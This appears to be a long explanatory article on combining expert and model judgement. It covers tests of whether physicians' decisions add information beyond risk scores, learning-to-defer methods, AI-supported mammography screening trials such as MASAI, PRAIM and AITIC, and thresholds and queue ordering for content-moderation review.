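This is smallest when *β* = Cov(*Y*, *Ŷ*) / Var(*Ŷ*), which gives

Var(*Y*) − Cov(*Y*, *Ŷ*)² / Var(*Ŷ*)

The physician's judgment therefore cuts the error by Cov(*Y*, *Ŷ*)² / Var(*Ŷ*). Because *Ŷ* lies between 0 and 1, its variance is at most 1/4, which it reaches when half the values are 0 and half are 1. Dividing by 1/4 or less is the same as multiplying by 4 or more, so the cut is at least 4Cov(*Y*, *Ŷ*)². Combining this with the limit on the models gives the theorem:

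error with the physician + 4Cov(*Y*, *Ŷ*)² ≤ error of any model in the class + 2*α*

For example, suppose 40 of the 100 patients in a group need care. Predicting a 40% risk for everyone has a squared error of 0.24. The physician admits 50 patients, including 30 of the 40. The covariance is 0.30 − 0.40 × 0.50 = 0.10, so the error falls by 0.04 to 0.20. The formula predicts a 60% risk for the patients the physician admitted and 20% for the others. If *α* is 0.01, no model in the class can have an error below 0.22. If *α* were 0.02 or more, the theorem would no longer show that the physician's judgment has a lower error than the best model.

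Another theorem in the paper covers models that give only yes-or-no answers. If one of them accounted for all the useful information in the physician's judgment, the covariance could not exceed √(*α*/2), which is about 0.07 when *α* is 0.01. The covariance in the example is 0.10, so no yes-or-no model in the class accounts for all of that information. The expert's input can also be non-numerical, such as a physician's written notes, as long as a second model converts it into well-calibrated predictions.

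### Seven groups of bleeding patients

All this assumes the researchers know the true averages in each group, but in practice they have to estimate them. For the bleeding study, Alur and colleagues used 2,893 patients to form the groups and the other 724 to test the results. The models were decision trees with up to three levels that took the nine recorded facts and the score as inputs.

The procedure produced seven groups. Physicians' decisions still helped predict outcomes within groups, and they added the most in one of them. But in the highest-risk group, physicians admitted everyone, so their decisions contained no information about who was worse off.

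Including the physicians' decisions reduced the overall squared error only slightly, from 0.144 to 0.136, and the difference was not statistically significant. One likely reason is that a yes-or-no decision reveals little about how worried the physician was, especially when physicians admit 86% of patients.

A hospital could also divide the decisions by group, choosing for each one whether to admit everyone, discharge everyone or let the physician decide. With seven groups, that gives 3⁷ = 2,187 possible rules, and the paper highlights two. For comparison, the last row of the table shows a plain threshold on the score, measured on all 3,617 patients.

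| Rule | Automated | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians decide every case | 0% | 99.7% | 23.0% |
| Admit everyone in the highest-risk group, physicians decide the rest | 7.6% | 99.7% | 23.0% |
| Physicians decide in one group only | 86% | 97.4% | 46.4% |
| Admit if score is above 2 | 100% | 97% | 43% |

Physicians had admitted every patient in the highest-risk group, so admitting that group automatically gave the same results. Doing so would help by stopping a busy physician from sending home someone in obvious danger. Leaving only one group to the physicians and automating the rest would avoid roughly 135 unnecessary admissions per 1,000 patients, but it would miss about 10 more patients who needed care. The sensitivity of this approach is also below the 99% that guidelines require.

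The physicians may contribute little to this second rule, because the plain threshold does almost as well without them. The researchers also measured all the possible rules on the same 724 patients before highlighting these two, which tends to make the best-looking rules seem better than they are. The study is good evidence that physicians' decisions contain information the nine inputs lack, but weak evidence that these rules use it well.

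### Missing from the records, or only from the model

A physician can easily have information that a model with only nine inputs lacks. If the hospital added blood thinners as a tenth input, the physician would lose that advantage for every patient with an up-to-date medication list. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) uses the term marginal value for the improvement that one source of information brings to someone who already has the other. A physician's marginal value can fall without any loss of skill when the model gains information that only the physician had.

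*Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) measures the value of this information by comparing the best decisions possible with both the expert's information and the model's output to the best possible with only one. Real decision makers usually fall short of that ideal, partly because they don't know how good the other source is. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) shows that a person can guarantee an improvement despite this uncertainty if the model's errors are negatively correlated with their own. This condition is hard to meet, and having information the model lacks isn't enough to ensure it.

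Sometimes the information is in the model's input but the model fails to extract it. *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* compares eight models with three radiologists on 500 chest X-rays, some of which showed a partly or fully collapsed lung. The models and the radiologists were about equally accurate overall. All eight models predicted a collapse on 148 of the X-rays. Of these patients, the radiologists correctly cleared between 19% and 48% of those who had no collapse, but missed between 7% and 27% of those who had one.

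The radiologists saw only the X-rays, so they had no side information, and a better model could in principle match them. The comparison also used the models' yes-or-no answers, and their underlying probabilities might have separated some of the 148. It treated the majority opinion of five other radiologists as the correct answer, so the three radiologists may have seemed well informed partly because they read X-rays the way their colleagues do.

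Researchers are also giving models more of what clinicians notice. In *Sepsis Prediction at Emergency Department Triage Using Natural Language Processing*, Brann, Sterling and colleagues (2024) used records of about 1.06 million emergency visits to build a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Its inputs include the notes nurses write when patients arrive. *Deep Learning for Identification of Acute Illness and Facial Cues of Illness* applies the same idea to the signs of illness doctors see in a patient's face. A hotline could likewise give a model the call recording as well as the family's history.

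A nurse's note exists only because a nurse looked at the patient. If the nurse writes that the patient is grey and confused, an observation the model lacked becomes one of its inputs. Test results can also reflect a clinician's judgment, because doctors order some tests only when they suspect a particular illness. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* describes a sepsis model that uses only data available at triage, to reduce its dependence on this "diagnostic suspicion". A model that outperforms doctors with the help of these notes and test results might do worse if the hospital relied on it and doctors examined fewer patients.

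If a model had all the notes, images and recordings, the expert's remaining advantage would be information that nobody has recorded yet. A physician can press on a patient's abdomen or ask an unplanned question after an odd answer. Language models can also ask questions, but physical examination may be harder to replace.

The value of a clinician's impression also depends on the outcome being predicted. In *Clinical Gestalt to Predict Bacterial Infection and Mortality in Emergency Department Patients*, emergency physicians' overall impressions identified bacterial infections more accurately than blood markers and standard scores did, but were of limited value in predicting which patients would die.

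### Is an admission a prediction?

The bleeding study treats admission as a prediction that the patient will need care, and discharge as a prediction that they won't. But physicians admit many patients as a precaution. They may also admit a frail patient who lives alone, or discharge someone who insists on leaving.

Physicians' general caution doesn't invalidate the test or the formula. Both depend on whether, among patients who look alike to the model, physicians are more likely to admit those who turn out to need care. But other reasons for admission can add noise and hide some of what the physicians know. Asking each physician for a probability before the decision would be better, because it would distinguish a mild worry from near certainty.

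### When the decision changes the outcome

A more serious problem is that admission itself can affect whether a patient counts as having needed care. In the bleeding study, one of the outcomes that counted as needing care was an urgent procedure in hospital, which only admitted patients could have.

A physician who decided by tossing a coin could have passed this test. Suppose that patients count as having needed care if they have a procedure after being admitted, or if they return or die after being sent home. Among otherwise identical patients, 20% of those admitted might have a procedure, while only 1% of those sent home return or die, because the bleeding usually stops by itself. In pairs with one patient admitted, one sent home and only one who counts as having needed care, that patient would be the admitted one about 25 times as often as the one sent home. The real ratio was 42 to 2,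 or 21 to 1.

That could explain the whole result only if nearly all the patients who had a procedure would have recovered without it, which seems unlikely for urgent treatment. It could still explain part of the result. Alur and colleagues argue that the problem is limited because a specialist, not the emergency physician, usually decides on the procedure, and because the data show when discharged patients return. But the data cover only one hospital system, so a patient who went elsewhere could wrongly count as safe to send home. This is a version of the selective labels problem, which *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) describes as harder when the decision maker has information outside the records.

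Treatment can also hide expertise. If a physician admits exactly the patients who would otherwise die, and the hospital saves them, the data will record no deaths and so won't show that the physician judged their risk correctly. The X-ray study avoids both problems, because a radiologist's opinion can't change whether the lung had collapsed when the image was taken.

*Discretion in the Loop* (Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues, 2025) extends the test to college advisers, whose job is to change outcomes. At Georgia State University, software flagged students at risk, and five advisers logged what they did in 5,269 meetings. In an example based on a real case, a student could not walk far, so the adviser arranged a timetable with classrooms close together. The researchers call an action "expertly targeted" if it helps the student, the adviser chose it because of information the algorithm lacked,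 and it works better for this student because of that information.

Schechtman and colleagues prove that data on the algorithm's inputs, the advisers' actions and the students' outcomes can't establish on their own that the advisers used information the algorithm lacked. A positive test shows only that the action changed some students' outcomes, that unrecorded information influenced the advisers, or both. Five of the 20 kinds of action tested positive, and the researchers estimate that two in three of the advisers' actions were plausibly expertly targeted. They also read the advisers' comments, which mention money troubles, career goals and personal circumstances. The comments are direct evidence that the advisers used unrecorded information, but not that the advice worked.

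*Testing Decision Makers without Counterfactuals* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about advice in general. If people make the best decisions they can with the information they have, the resulting data can't show whether following an adviser would have led to better results. To find out, a hospital would have to vary how decisions are made, for example by choosing at random whether to follow the physician or the score in each borderline case.

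## Choosing which cases go to a person

The simplest way to divide cases between a model and a person is to send the person the cases the model is unsure about. If the model gives a scan a 2% or a 98% chance of showing cancer, its answer stands. If it gives 50%, a radiologist decides.

*Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral* (Mao, 2025) traces this rule to C. K. Chow's work in 1957 and 1970 on the tradeoff between errors and rejected cases. If, for example, declining to answer always counts as one tenth as bad as an error, a model should decline whenever its chance of being wrong is above 10%.

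A fixed penalty for sending a case to a person makes sense if the reviewer handles all such cases equally well. Real reviewers don't, and they may do worst on the cases that confuse the model, since a blurred image, for example, is hard for anyone to read. A confidence threshold also misses the errors the model makes confidently. Mao cites a 2016 paper in which Cortes, DeSalvo and Mohri showed that such a threshold usually can't give the best result unless the model's predictions are already as good as they could be.

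### When a review is worth its cost

A better rule takes the person's errors into account. The model should defer when

model's expected loss > person's expected loss + cost of review

If all errors are equally bad, the expected loss from errors is the chance of an error. Suppose a hospital counts an error as a loss of 1 and a review as a loss of 0.05, so it would accept up to 20 reviews to prevent one error. On scans where the model errs 30% of the time and the radiologist 5%, the expected loss is 0.30 if the model decides and 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.10 if the radiologist does, so the model should defer. Where the model errs 20% of the time and the radiologist 25%, the losses are 0.20 and 0.30, so the model should decide.

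The table applies the rule to 1,000 invented scans.

| Scans | Number | Model errs | Radiologist errs | Radiologist's errors plus review cost | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faint shadows | 100 | 30% | 5% | 10% | Radiologist |
| Blurred images | 200 | 20% | 25% | 30% | Model |
| Unusual anatomy | 100 | 10% | 2% | 7% | Radiologist |
| Clear images | 600 | 1% | 1% | 6% | Model |

If the model's confidence matches its accuracy, the simple rule would send the radiologist the images with faint shadows and the blurred images. The better rule would still send the images with faint shadows, but would send those with unusual anatomy instead of the blurred ones.

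| Arrangement | Errors | Reviews | Errors plus review cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model decides everything | 86 | 0 | 86 |
| Radiologist decides everything | 63 | 1,000 | 113 |
| Radiologist decides the 300 least certain scans | 71 | 300 | 86 |
| Radiologist decides where the better rule says so | 53 | 200 | 63 |

Under the simple rule, the radiologist prevents 25 errors on the faint shadows but adds 10 on the blurred images. This net reduction of 15 errors barely justifies the 300 reviews. The better rule prevents more errors with fewer reviews.

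Errors are rarely equally bad. If a false alarm counts as a twentieth of a missed cancer, a scan with a 2% chance of a missed cancer has an expected loss of 0.02, twice that of a scan with a 20% chance of a false alarm. The burden of review also varies. A platform with a long queue of posts should require a higher expected loss before sending a post to a person, because each review delays another.

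The expert's side information lowers the expert's error rate, so the rule partly accounts for it. But the rule must choose cases using only the model's inputs. If the records don't mention blood thinners, the rule can't pick out the bleeding patients who take them. At best, it can learn that physicians do better than the model on some group of similar-looking patients and send that whole group to physicians.

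### Learning to defer

To apply the better rule, developers need to estimate two error rates for each new case. Learning to defer is a family of methods for learning to make these estimates from past cases. Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer*, credit the modern formulation to Madras and colleagues (2018) and to Mozannar and Sontag (2020).

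Each training case consists of the inputs *x*, the correct answer *y* and the expert's answer *m*. A program uses these cases to learn a classifier, which gives the model's answer *h*(*x*), and a router, which selects either that answer or the expert's. If expert review adds 0.05 to the loss, each case has one of four possible losses.

| | Answer is right | Answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model decides | 0 | 1 |
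| Expert decides | 0.05 | 1.05 |

If *r*(*x*) is 1 when the router defers and 0 when it doesn't, **1**[…] is 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise, and *c* is the cost of review, then

loss = (1 − *r*(*x*)) × **1**[*h*(*x*) ≠ *y*] + *r*(*x*) × (**1**[*m* ≠ *y*] + *c*)

The aim is to minimize the average loss. If the program had the true probabilities, it could do this by applying the rule from the previous section to each case separately, choosing the action with the lower expected loss.

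In practice, a program learns by making small adjustments to the numbers inside the model and keeping the ones that reduce the loss. This doesn't work with the deferral loss, which jumps when an adjustment changes a decision and otherwise stays the same. Most small adjustments change no decision, so the program can't tell which direction to go.

Developers therefore minimise a surrogate loss, a smooth substitute that responds to every small adjustment. Mozannar and Sontag's version treats "defer" as an extra answer. For a mammogram, the program divides 100% among "cancer", "no cancer" and "defer", and picks the answer with the largest share. With *q* for these shares, the surrogate loss is

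−log *q*(correct answer) − **1**[*m* = *y*] × log *q*(defer)

The first term rewards the program for giving a large share to the correct answer. The second rewards it for giving a large share to "defer", but only on cases the expert got right.

Suppose that 70% of scans of a certain kind show cancer and the radiologist is right 95% of the time. The surrogate loss is smallest when the shares for "cancer", "no cancer" and "defer" are in the ratio 70 : 30 : 95, or 36%, 15% and 49%. "Defer" has the largest share, so the radiologist decides. If 80% of the scans show cancer and the radiologist is right 75% of the time, the shares are 46%, 11% and 43%, and the model answers "cancer". Both decisions are right when there is no need to limit reviews. To send fewer scans to the radiologist, developers reduce the weight of the second term.

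A surrogate is useful only if minimising it also minimises the loss that developers care about. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025) define several guarantees that it will. A surrogate is Bayes-consistent if, as its average value approaches the lowest possible, the average deferral loss does too. This guarantee assumes that the program can choose among all conceivable functions, but developers have to pick a limited family, such as neural networks of a certain size. A surrogate is realizable *H*-consistent if minimising it finds a member of the family *H* with zero deferral loss whenever one exists. Mozannar and Sontag's surrogate is Bayes-consistent but not realizable *H*-consistent. Mao and colleagues construct surrogates with both properties for settings with several experts.

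Neither property guarantees good results from a few thousand patients, so a hospital would still have to test the finished system on patients whose data had not been used to build the program.

Developers can train the classifier and the router in one stage or two. In one-stage training, they train both together, so the classifier can specialize in the cases it will decide. In two-stage training, they train only the router, using an existing classifier that stays fixed. A hospital that buys a commercial model usually can't retrain it, so two-stage training is more practical.

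### Several experts, limited budgets and changing staff

A hospital's radiologists may each be good at different things. The natural way to extend Mozannar and Sontag's surrogate to several radiologists is to add a "defer" answer for each, but Montreuil and colleagues show that this can distort training. A scan that three radiologists all get right gets four times the weight of one they all get wrong. Adding a radiologist who duplicates another can therefore make the classifier worse.

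An earlier remedy rewards only the highest-scoring expert among those who were right. This lowers the scores of the other correct experts, so a specialist in a rare condition may never get any cases. Montreuil and colleagues instead estimate each expert's accuracy separately from the model's answer. On a dataset of clothing photographs, their method beat the standard one in all 36 matched comparisons.

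Training a system to route cases also takes up experts' time. Standard methods need every expert's answer on every training case, so 10 radiologists and 10,000 scans would mean 100,000 readings. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that requests fewer answers. It keeps a set of routing rules that still look plausible. For each case, it picks one expert at random and is more likely to request that expert's answer when the plausible rules differ on the case. It gives extra weight to answers it was unlikely to request, to correct for the uneven sampling. In the paper's experiments, the method matched the accuracy of standard training with fewer than 40% of the queries.

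Experts also come and go, get tired and improve. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Dang, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) studies a program that keeps learning as the staff changes and gets feedback only on whether the answer it used was right. To learn about the alternatives, the program occasionally picks an answer or an available expert at random. Dang and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, its total excess loss over *T* cases grows no faster than *T*^(2/3). The average excess per case therefore shrinks towards zero, but a tenfold improvement in the guarantee takes a thousand times as many cases. A hospital could hardly accept random diagnoses, and it may not learn for two years that a mammogram was misread.

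All these methods need cases with both the expert's own answer and a reliable record of the outcome. Breast screening has an unusually large supply of them, because many programmes record two readings of each mammogram and cancer registries show which women later developed the disease. Child protection hotlines record their workers' decisions but rarely find out whether the reports they close were true. The experts should also have given their answers under conditions like those they will work in after deployment. A radiologist's error rate on a normal day's scans may not hold on a day when every scan is difficult.

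No hospital appears to use a learned deferral rule of this kind in routine care. Breast screening programmes that use a model to allocate work apply fixed thresholds to its score.

### From past mammograms to working clinics

The best-known medical test of learned deferral is CoDoC (Complementarity-Driven Deferral to Clinical Workflow), which Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues described in *Nature Medicine* in 2023. CoDoC is a two-stage method that works with an existing model and doesn't use the image as input. It compares the model's scores and the clinicians' decisions with the true outcomes for a set of past patients to find the ranges of scores in which clinicians did better than the model. It then defers to a clinician when a new patient's score falls in one of those ranges.

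On past mammograms from the United Kingdom, CoDoC produced 25% fewer false positives than double reading, with the same rate of missed cancers, and would have cut the clinicians' workload by 66%. It was less consistent on chest X-rays for tuberculosis, reducing false positives by 5 to 15% with three of the five commercial models tested.

A German study tested a simpler version of the idea, in which the model classified the scans on which its confidence was high and radiologists read the rest. The full dataset held 1.2 million mammograms, according to AuntMinnie's *Radiologists and AI*. In a test set, the software alone detected 84.6% of the cancers, compared with about 87% for the average radiologist. The combination did better than either.

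In both studies, the researchers calculated what would have happened to past patients. When the model flagged a woman whom the radiologists had cleared, it is hard to know whether the model was right, because she had no biopsy at the time. The researchers also assumed that radiologists read cases the same way when a model has chosen them, which only a study in working clinics can test.

### MASAI: one reader or two

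In *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population*, which used Danish records of about 258,000 mammograms, double reading raised sensitivity from 63.7% for the first reader alone to 73.9%, at nearly the same specificity. But most second readings confirm that a woman does not have cancer. The MASAI trial in Sweden used a fixed threshold to decide which mammograms needed a second radiologist.

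One radiologist read the examinations that the Transpara program scored from 1 to 9, and two read those it scored 10. The program gave the top score to 7% of examinations, slightly fewer than the 10% its developers intended. Lång and colleagues reported how the cancers were distributed across the scores among the first 39,996 women in the AI group. The table omits 306 examinations that the program could not score.

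| Score | Examinations | Radiologists | Cancers found | Examinations per cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | One | 6 | About 5,000 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | One | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | 2,875 | Two | 208 | 14 |

These figures show why a second reading is worth much more for some scans than for others. If a second radiologist found 50% more cancers among scans that scored 1 to 7, each extra cancer would take about 10,000 readings. If the second radiologist found only 10% more among scans that scored 10, each would take about 140. The rule doesn't estimate how good each radiologist is, but cancer is so rare among the low-scoring scans that a second reader has almost none to find.

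Lång and colleagues let the radiologists see the score so that it would influence their decisions. They expected radiologists to recall women with high scores more readily and those with low scores less readily.

The full trial included 105,915 women. The table combines results from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* and from Gommers and colleagues, and takes the number of interval cancers from Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. Interval cancers are cancers diagnosed after a clear mammogram and before the next one is due, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. The number of false alarms is the number of recalls minus the number of cancers found.

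| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Radiologists in the AI group found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings and almost the same number of false alarms. The researchers did not time the readings, but Lång and colleagues estimated that, for the first 80,000 women, one radiologist reading 50 examinations an hour would have saved 4.6 months.

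The trial mainly tested whether interval cancers would increase. The researchers had decided in advance to accept up to 20% more of them because the method saves work. There were 12% fewer, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% fewer to 18% more. The method therefore stayed within the limit, but the trial didn't show that it prevents interval cancers. There were also fewer interval cancers of the more worrying kinds, including 38 large ones compared with 48, though these numbers are small.

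The higher sensitivity is less impressive than it looks, because screening in the AI group found 76 more cancers but only 11 fewer appeared in the following interval. Most of the extra cancers would therefore have surfaced after that interval or never caused trouble. Finding such harmless cancers is overdiagnosis, and it leads to unnecessary treatment. Of the extra cancers, 23 were in situ, meaning they had not spread into surrounding tissue. None of that increase was in the lowest grade, which is the most likely to be harmless, so overdiagnosis probably explains only part of the gap between the 76 and the 11. The next screening round should help settle this, because earlier detection would leave fewer cancers to find.

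MASAI tested the allocation rule, the visible scores and the marks on suspicious spots together. The scores and marks probably account for the extra cancers found, since the rule itself only removed readings. The trial is good evidence that a screening programme can drop the second reading for about nine in ten women if the remaining radiologist has this help, but it doesn't show that one unaided radiologist would be enough. The trial took place at a single reading centre with mostly experienced staff, and Lång and colleagues warn that radiologists may come to rely too much on the software over time.

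### PRAIM: a normal tag and a safety net

Swedish radiologists saw the score before they read a scan, but in Germany's PRAIM study the AI's most important warning appeared only after the radiologist had made a first decision. The study, reported in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025), followed 461,818 women aged 50 to 69 at 12 screening sites. Two radiologists read each mammogram independently, and if either found it suspicious, they discussed it at a consensus conference with a head radiologist.

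The software, Vara MG, has two thresholds. It tags the least suspicious scans, nearly 60% of the total, as "normal" in the radiologist's worklist. If a radiologist marks one of the most suspicious 1.5% as clear, a safety-net alert shows the suspicious region and prompts the radiologist to reconsider. Scans between the thresholds get no tag or alert, so the model gives advice only when its confidence is high.

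In the AI group, at least one of the two radiologists used the software. After statistical adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in this group and 5.7 in the control group, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). They recalled 37.4 women per 1,000 in the AI group and 38.3 in the control group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The safety-net alert appeared for 2,233 of the 260,739 women in the AI group. Radiologists changed their minds in 1,077 of these cases, or 48%, and 204 of those women had cancer. Eisemann and colleagues count these as cancers that radiologists would otherwise have missed, though the second radiologist may have noticed some of them independently. Nobody yet knows how many of the women whose alerts the radiologists rejected had cancer.

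The normal tags give a good measure of what people add when they check the model's easiest cases. Radiologists read all 154,891 scans with this tag in the AI group. They recalled 1,905 of the women and found 20 cancers, about one for every 95 recalls. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if nobody had read these scans, the detection rate would still have been 16.7% above the control group's, recalls would have been 15% below, and radiologists would have had 56.7% fewer scans to read.

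PRAIM is much larger than MASAI but is weaker evidence, because radiologists chose for each scan whether to use the software and could see the normal tag before choosing. Some used the software to read the scans tagged normal and then switched to another program for the rest, partly because the software lacked a zoom function. Eisemann and colleagues had not expected this and had to change their analysis plan. They gave the most weight to scans that were about equally likely to be read with or without the software, given the tag and the radiologists involved.

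This adjustment matters a lot, because without it the AI group had 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women against 6.0 in the other group, and a higher recall rate, 44.5 against 38.4. The adjusted results held up in several checks, including one with a placebo in place of the software. But the adjustment can't fully account for radiologists who switched programs because a particular scan looked difficult. Some of the researchers work for Vara, which makes the software.

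PRAIM has no results on interval cancers so far. Radiologists in the AI group found 1.4 in situ cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 0.8 in the control group, so overdiagnosis is a larger concern in PRAIM than in MASAI.

### Scans that nobody reads

Leaving low-risk mammograms entirely to the model would save far more work, but some cancers would be missed. *Can we reduce the workload of mammographic screening*, a 2019 study of 2,652 past examinations, estimated that leaving those the model scored 1 or 2 unread would have saved 17% of the work and missed 1% of the cancers. Leaving those scored 1 to 5 unread would have saved 47% of the work and missed 7% of the cancers.

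The AITIC trial in Córdoba, Spain, has now tested this on women attending screening. *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026), by Elías-Cabot, Romero-Martín and colleagues, reports on 31,301 women. Each woman's images went through two processes in parallel. In one, two radiologists read them without AI. In the other, the AI system Transpara classified images it scored from 1 to 7 as normal without a human reading them, and two radiologists read the rest with its help.

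The AI process needed 63.6% fewer readings and found 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 6.3. But it led to 14.8% more recalls, so it failed the trial's test for recalls, which allowed an increase of at most 5%.

OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* reports that the two processes together found 252 cancers, 54 of them only with AI and 24 only without it. In the AI process, radiologists had read 13 of those 24 and missed them, while the other 11 were among the 19,917 scans that nobody read. Reading each of those scans twice would have taken about 39,800 readings, or about 3,600 for each of the 11 cancers.

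Nine of the 11 cancers were in women who had tomosynthesis, a form of mammography that builds a three-dimensional image. The published percentages imply that about one in 1,000 of the unread tomosynthesis scans showed a cancer that the standard process found, compared with one in 5,400 of the unread ordinary mammograms. The second figure is close to the one in 5,000 for the same scores in MASAI. Both estimates are rough because there were so few cancers, but they suggest that a threshold that works for one kind of image may not be safe for another.

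The trial's result combines a gain from helping radiologists read some scans with a loss from leaving others unread. *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms* (2026), a page by ScreenPoint Medical, which makes Transpara, compares 11 cancers missed with the program to 54 missed without it, but the AI process missed 24. More importantly, the 54 cancers were in scans that radiologists read with the program's help, so a clinic could find them without leaving any scans unread. The reason to leave scans unread is to save time that radiologists could spend on other patients.

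AITIC can't show the effect on interval cancers, because any woman recalled by either process had further tests. To measure that effect, a trial would have to randomly assign women to have their low-risk scans read or left unread, then follow them for two years.

### Other ways to divide the readings

The model can also replace one of the two radiologists for every scan. In the Swedish trial ScreenTrustCAD, one radiologist and a model found 4% more cancers than two radiologists, according to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*. The model alone found 2% fewer than two radiologists, within the trial's allowed margin.

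Another option is to call in a second radiologist only when the first and the model disagree. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) compared 17 arrangements using the mammograms of 10,889 women in Aberdeen, all of whom had standard double reading. In one simulated arrangement, the model replaced the second radiologist whenever it agreed with the first that a scan was clear. This would have cut the workload by 37% and the recall rate by 12%, without missing any of the cancers that double reading found.

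The researchers tried one part of the plan on real patients. When the model flagged a scan that the radiologists had cleared, other radiologists looked at it again. They reviewed 1,345 scans, recalled 55 women and found 11 more cancers. Most of the reviews took less than 30 seconds. Adding these reviews to the simulated arrangement would have raised detection by 10.4% and cut the workload by up to 31%, with the recall rate almost unchanged. The simulations assume that the first radiologist would be just as careful without a colleague checking the same scans, which may not be true.

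All these arrangements depend on thresholds that can stop working as intended. In Aberdeen, the model flagged 14.6% of scans for recall, up from 13.0% in an earlier study with the same settings, possibly because of new software in the X-ray machines. Updating the model can have a similar effect. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared two versions of one model on the same past mammograms. The newer version gave its top score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, compared with 87.1% for the older one. Both versions gave the top score to about 45% of interval cancers, which radiologists had missed at screening.

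Some programmes already use models to reduce the number of readings. De Vries and colleagues list the Danish capital region and some clinics in Hungary and the United States as users of AI in breast screening, and Lund University reports that many Swedish regions have started introducing it. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that in Denmark the workload fell by 33.5% and detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 cancers per 1,000 women, although other changes may have contributed. However, ScreenPoint Medical states that neither the United States clearance nor the European certificate for its Transpara software covers reading scans without a radiologist.

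## Content moderation with limited review capacity

Human reviewers see hardly any of the posts on a large platform, whereas nearly every mammogram still gets at least one human reader. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) cites Meta's figures for spring 2023, when Facebook had about 15,000 reviewers for 60 billion posts a month, or four million posts per reviewer each month. A platform therefore has to decide which few posts reviewers see, in what order, and what happens to a post while it waits for review.

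### Two thresholds

Platforms usually set two thresholds on a model's estimated probability that a post breaks a rule, one for automatic removal and one for automatic approval, and send the posts in between to human reviewers. *Reliable Decision from Multiple Subtasks through Threshold Optimization* (2022) describes how the more useful threshold depends on where the posts come from. Posts that users have reported are often harmful, so the model saves reviewers the most work by removing the clearest violations. Many newly published posts are clearly harmless, so there it saves the most work by approving those.

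The thresholds follow from the costs of errors. Suppose that leaving up a violation is as costly as 10 reviews, that removing a harmless post is as costly as 20, and that reviewers are always right. If *p* is the chance of a violation, then

expected loss if the post stays up = 10 × *p*

expected loss if the platform removes it = 20 × (1 − *p*)

loss if a person reviews it = 1

A review is worthwhile when *p* is between 10% and 95%, because the loss from reviewing is then smaller than either of the other two losses. Without reviewers, the platform should remove posts with *p* above 67%, the point at which those two losses are equal.

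Reviewers may not have time to read every post between 10% and 95%, in which case reviewing one post takes time that another needed. To account for this, the platform can raise the cost it assigns to a review until the number of posts left for review matches the number reviewers can read. The last column of the table is invented.

| Cost assigned to a review | Leave up below | Remove above | Posts to review per day |
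|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 95% | 40,000 |
| 3 | 30% | 85% | 15,000 |
| 5 | 50% | 75% | 4,000 |

A platform whose reviewers can read 15,000 posts a day would use the thresholds in the middle row. If most of the reviewers left, it would have to use those in the last row, and the model would decide many posts on which it had low confidence. Reviewers' mistakes also make each review less valuable, which further narrows the range of scores sent for review.

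All this assumes the model is calibrated. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) compares ways of correcting the scores of guard models, which are language models that screen a chatbot's prompts and responses. Temperature scaling divides the model's raw scores by a constant, which makes all its predictions more or less confident. Contextual calibration runs the model on a nearly empty input and corrects for whichever answer comes out as more likely. Contextual calibration worked better on prompts for most of the models, while temperature scaling helped more on responses. A platform would therefore need to check its thresholds separately for each kind of content.

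### Which post to review first

Ordering the review queue by the chance of a violation is a poor method because it ignores how many people will see each post. A post with a 90% chance of violating the rules and 100 expected views has 90 expected harmful views. A post with a 30% chance and 10,000 expected views has 3,000, but this method would put it second.

Some violations are also much worse than others, some posts take longer to review, and a review can't undo views that have already happened. A better measure is

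harm prevented per minute = *p* × severity × views still to come / minutes of review

| Post | *p* | Severity | Views to come | Minutes | Harm prevented per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insult | 90% | 1 | 100 | 1 | 90 |
| Misleading advert | 30% | 1 | 10,000 | 1 | 3,000 |
| Possible threat in a video | 20% | 10 | 4,000 | 4 | 2,000 |
| The same advert a day later | 30% | 1 | 200 | 1 | 60 |

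A correct decision on the advert is worth 50 times as much on the first day as on the second. The formula applies to posts that stay up while they wait for review. If the platform has already removed a post, a review can only restore it, so the formula should use 1 − *p* as the chance and count the views the post is losing.

*QUEST* (Makhijani, Shah and colleagues, 2021) describes a similar measure at Facebook, based on predicted views, severity and review time. The QUEST program simulated Facebook's queues so that managers could test a change before making it. At Facebook, reviewers could take only posts that matched their skills, such as their languages, and the platform reordered queues as posts gained views.

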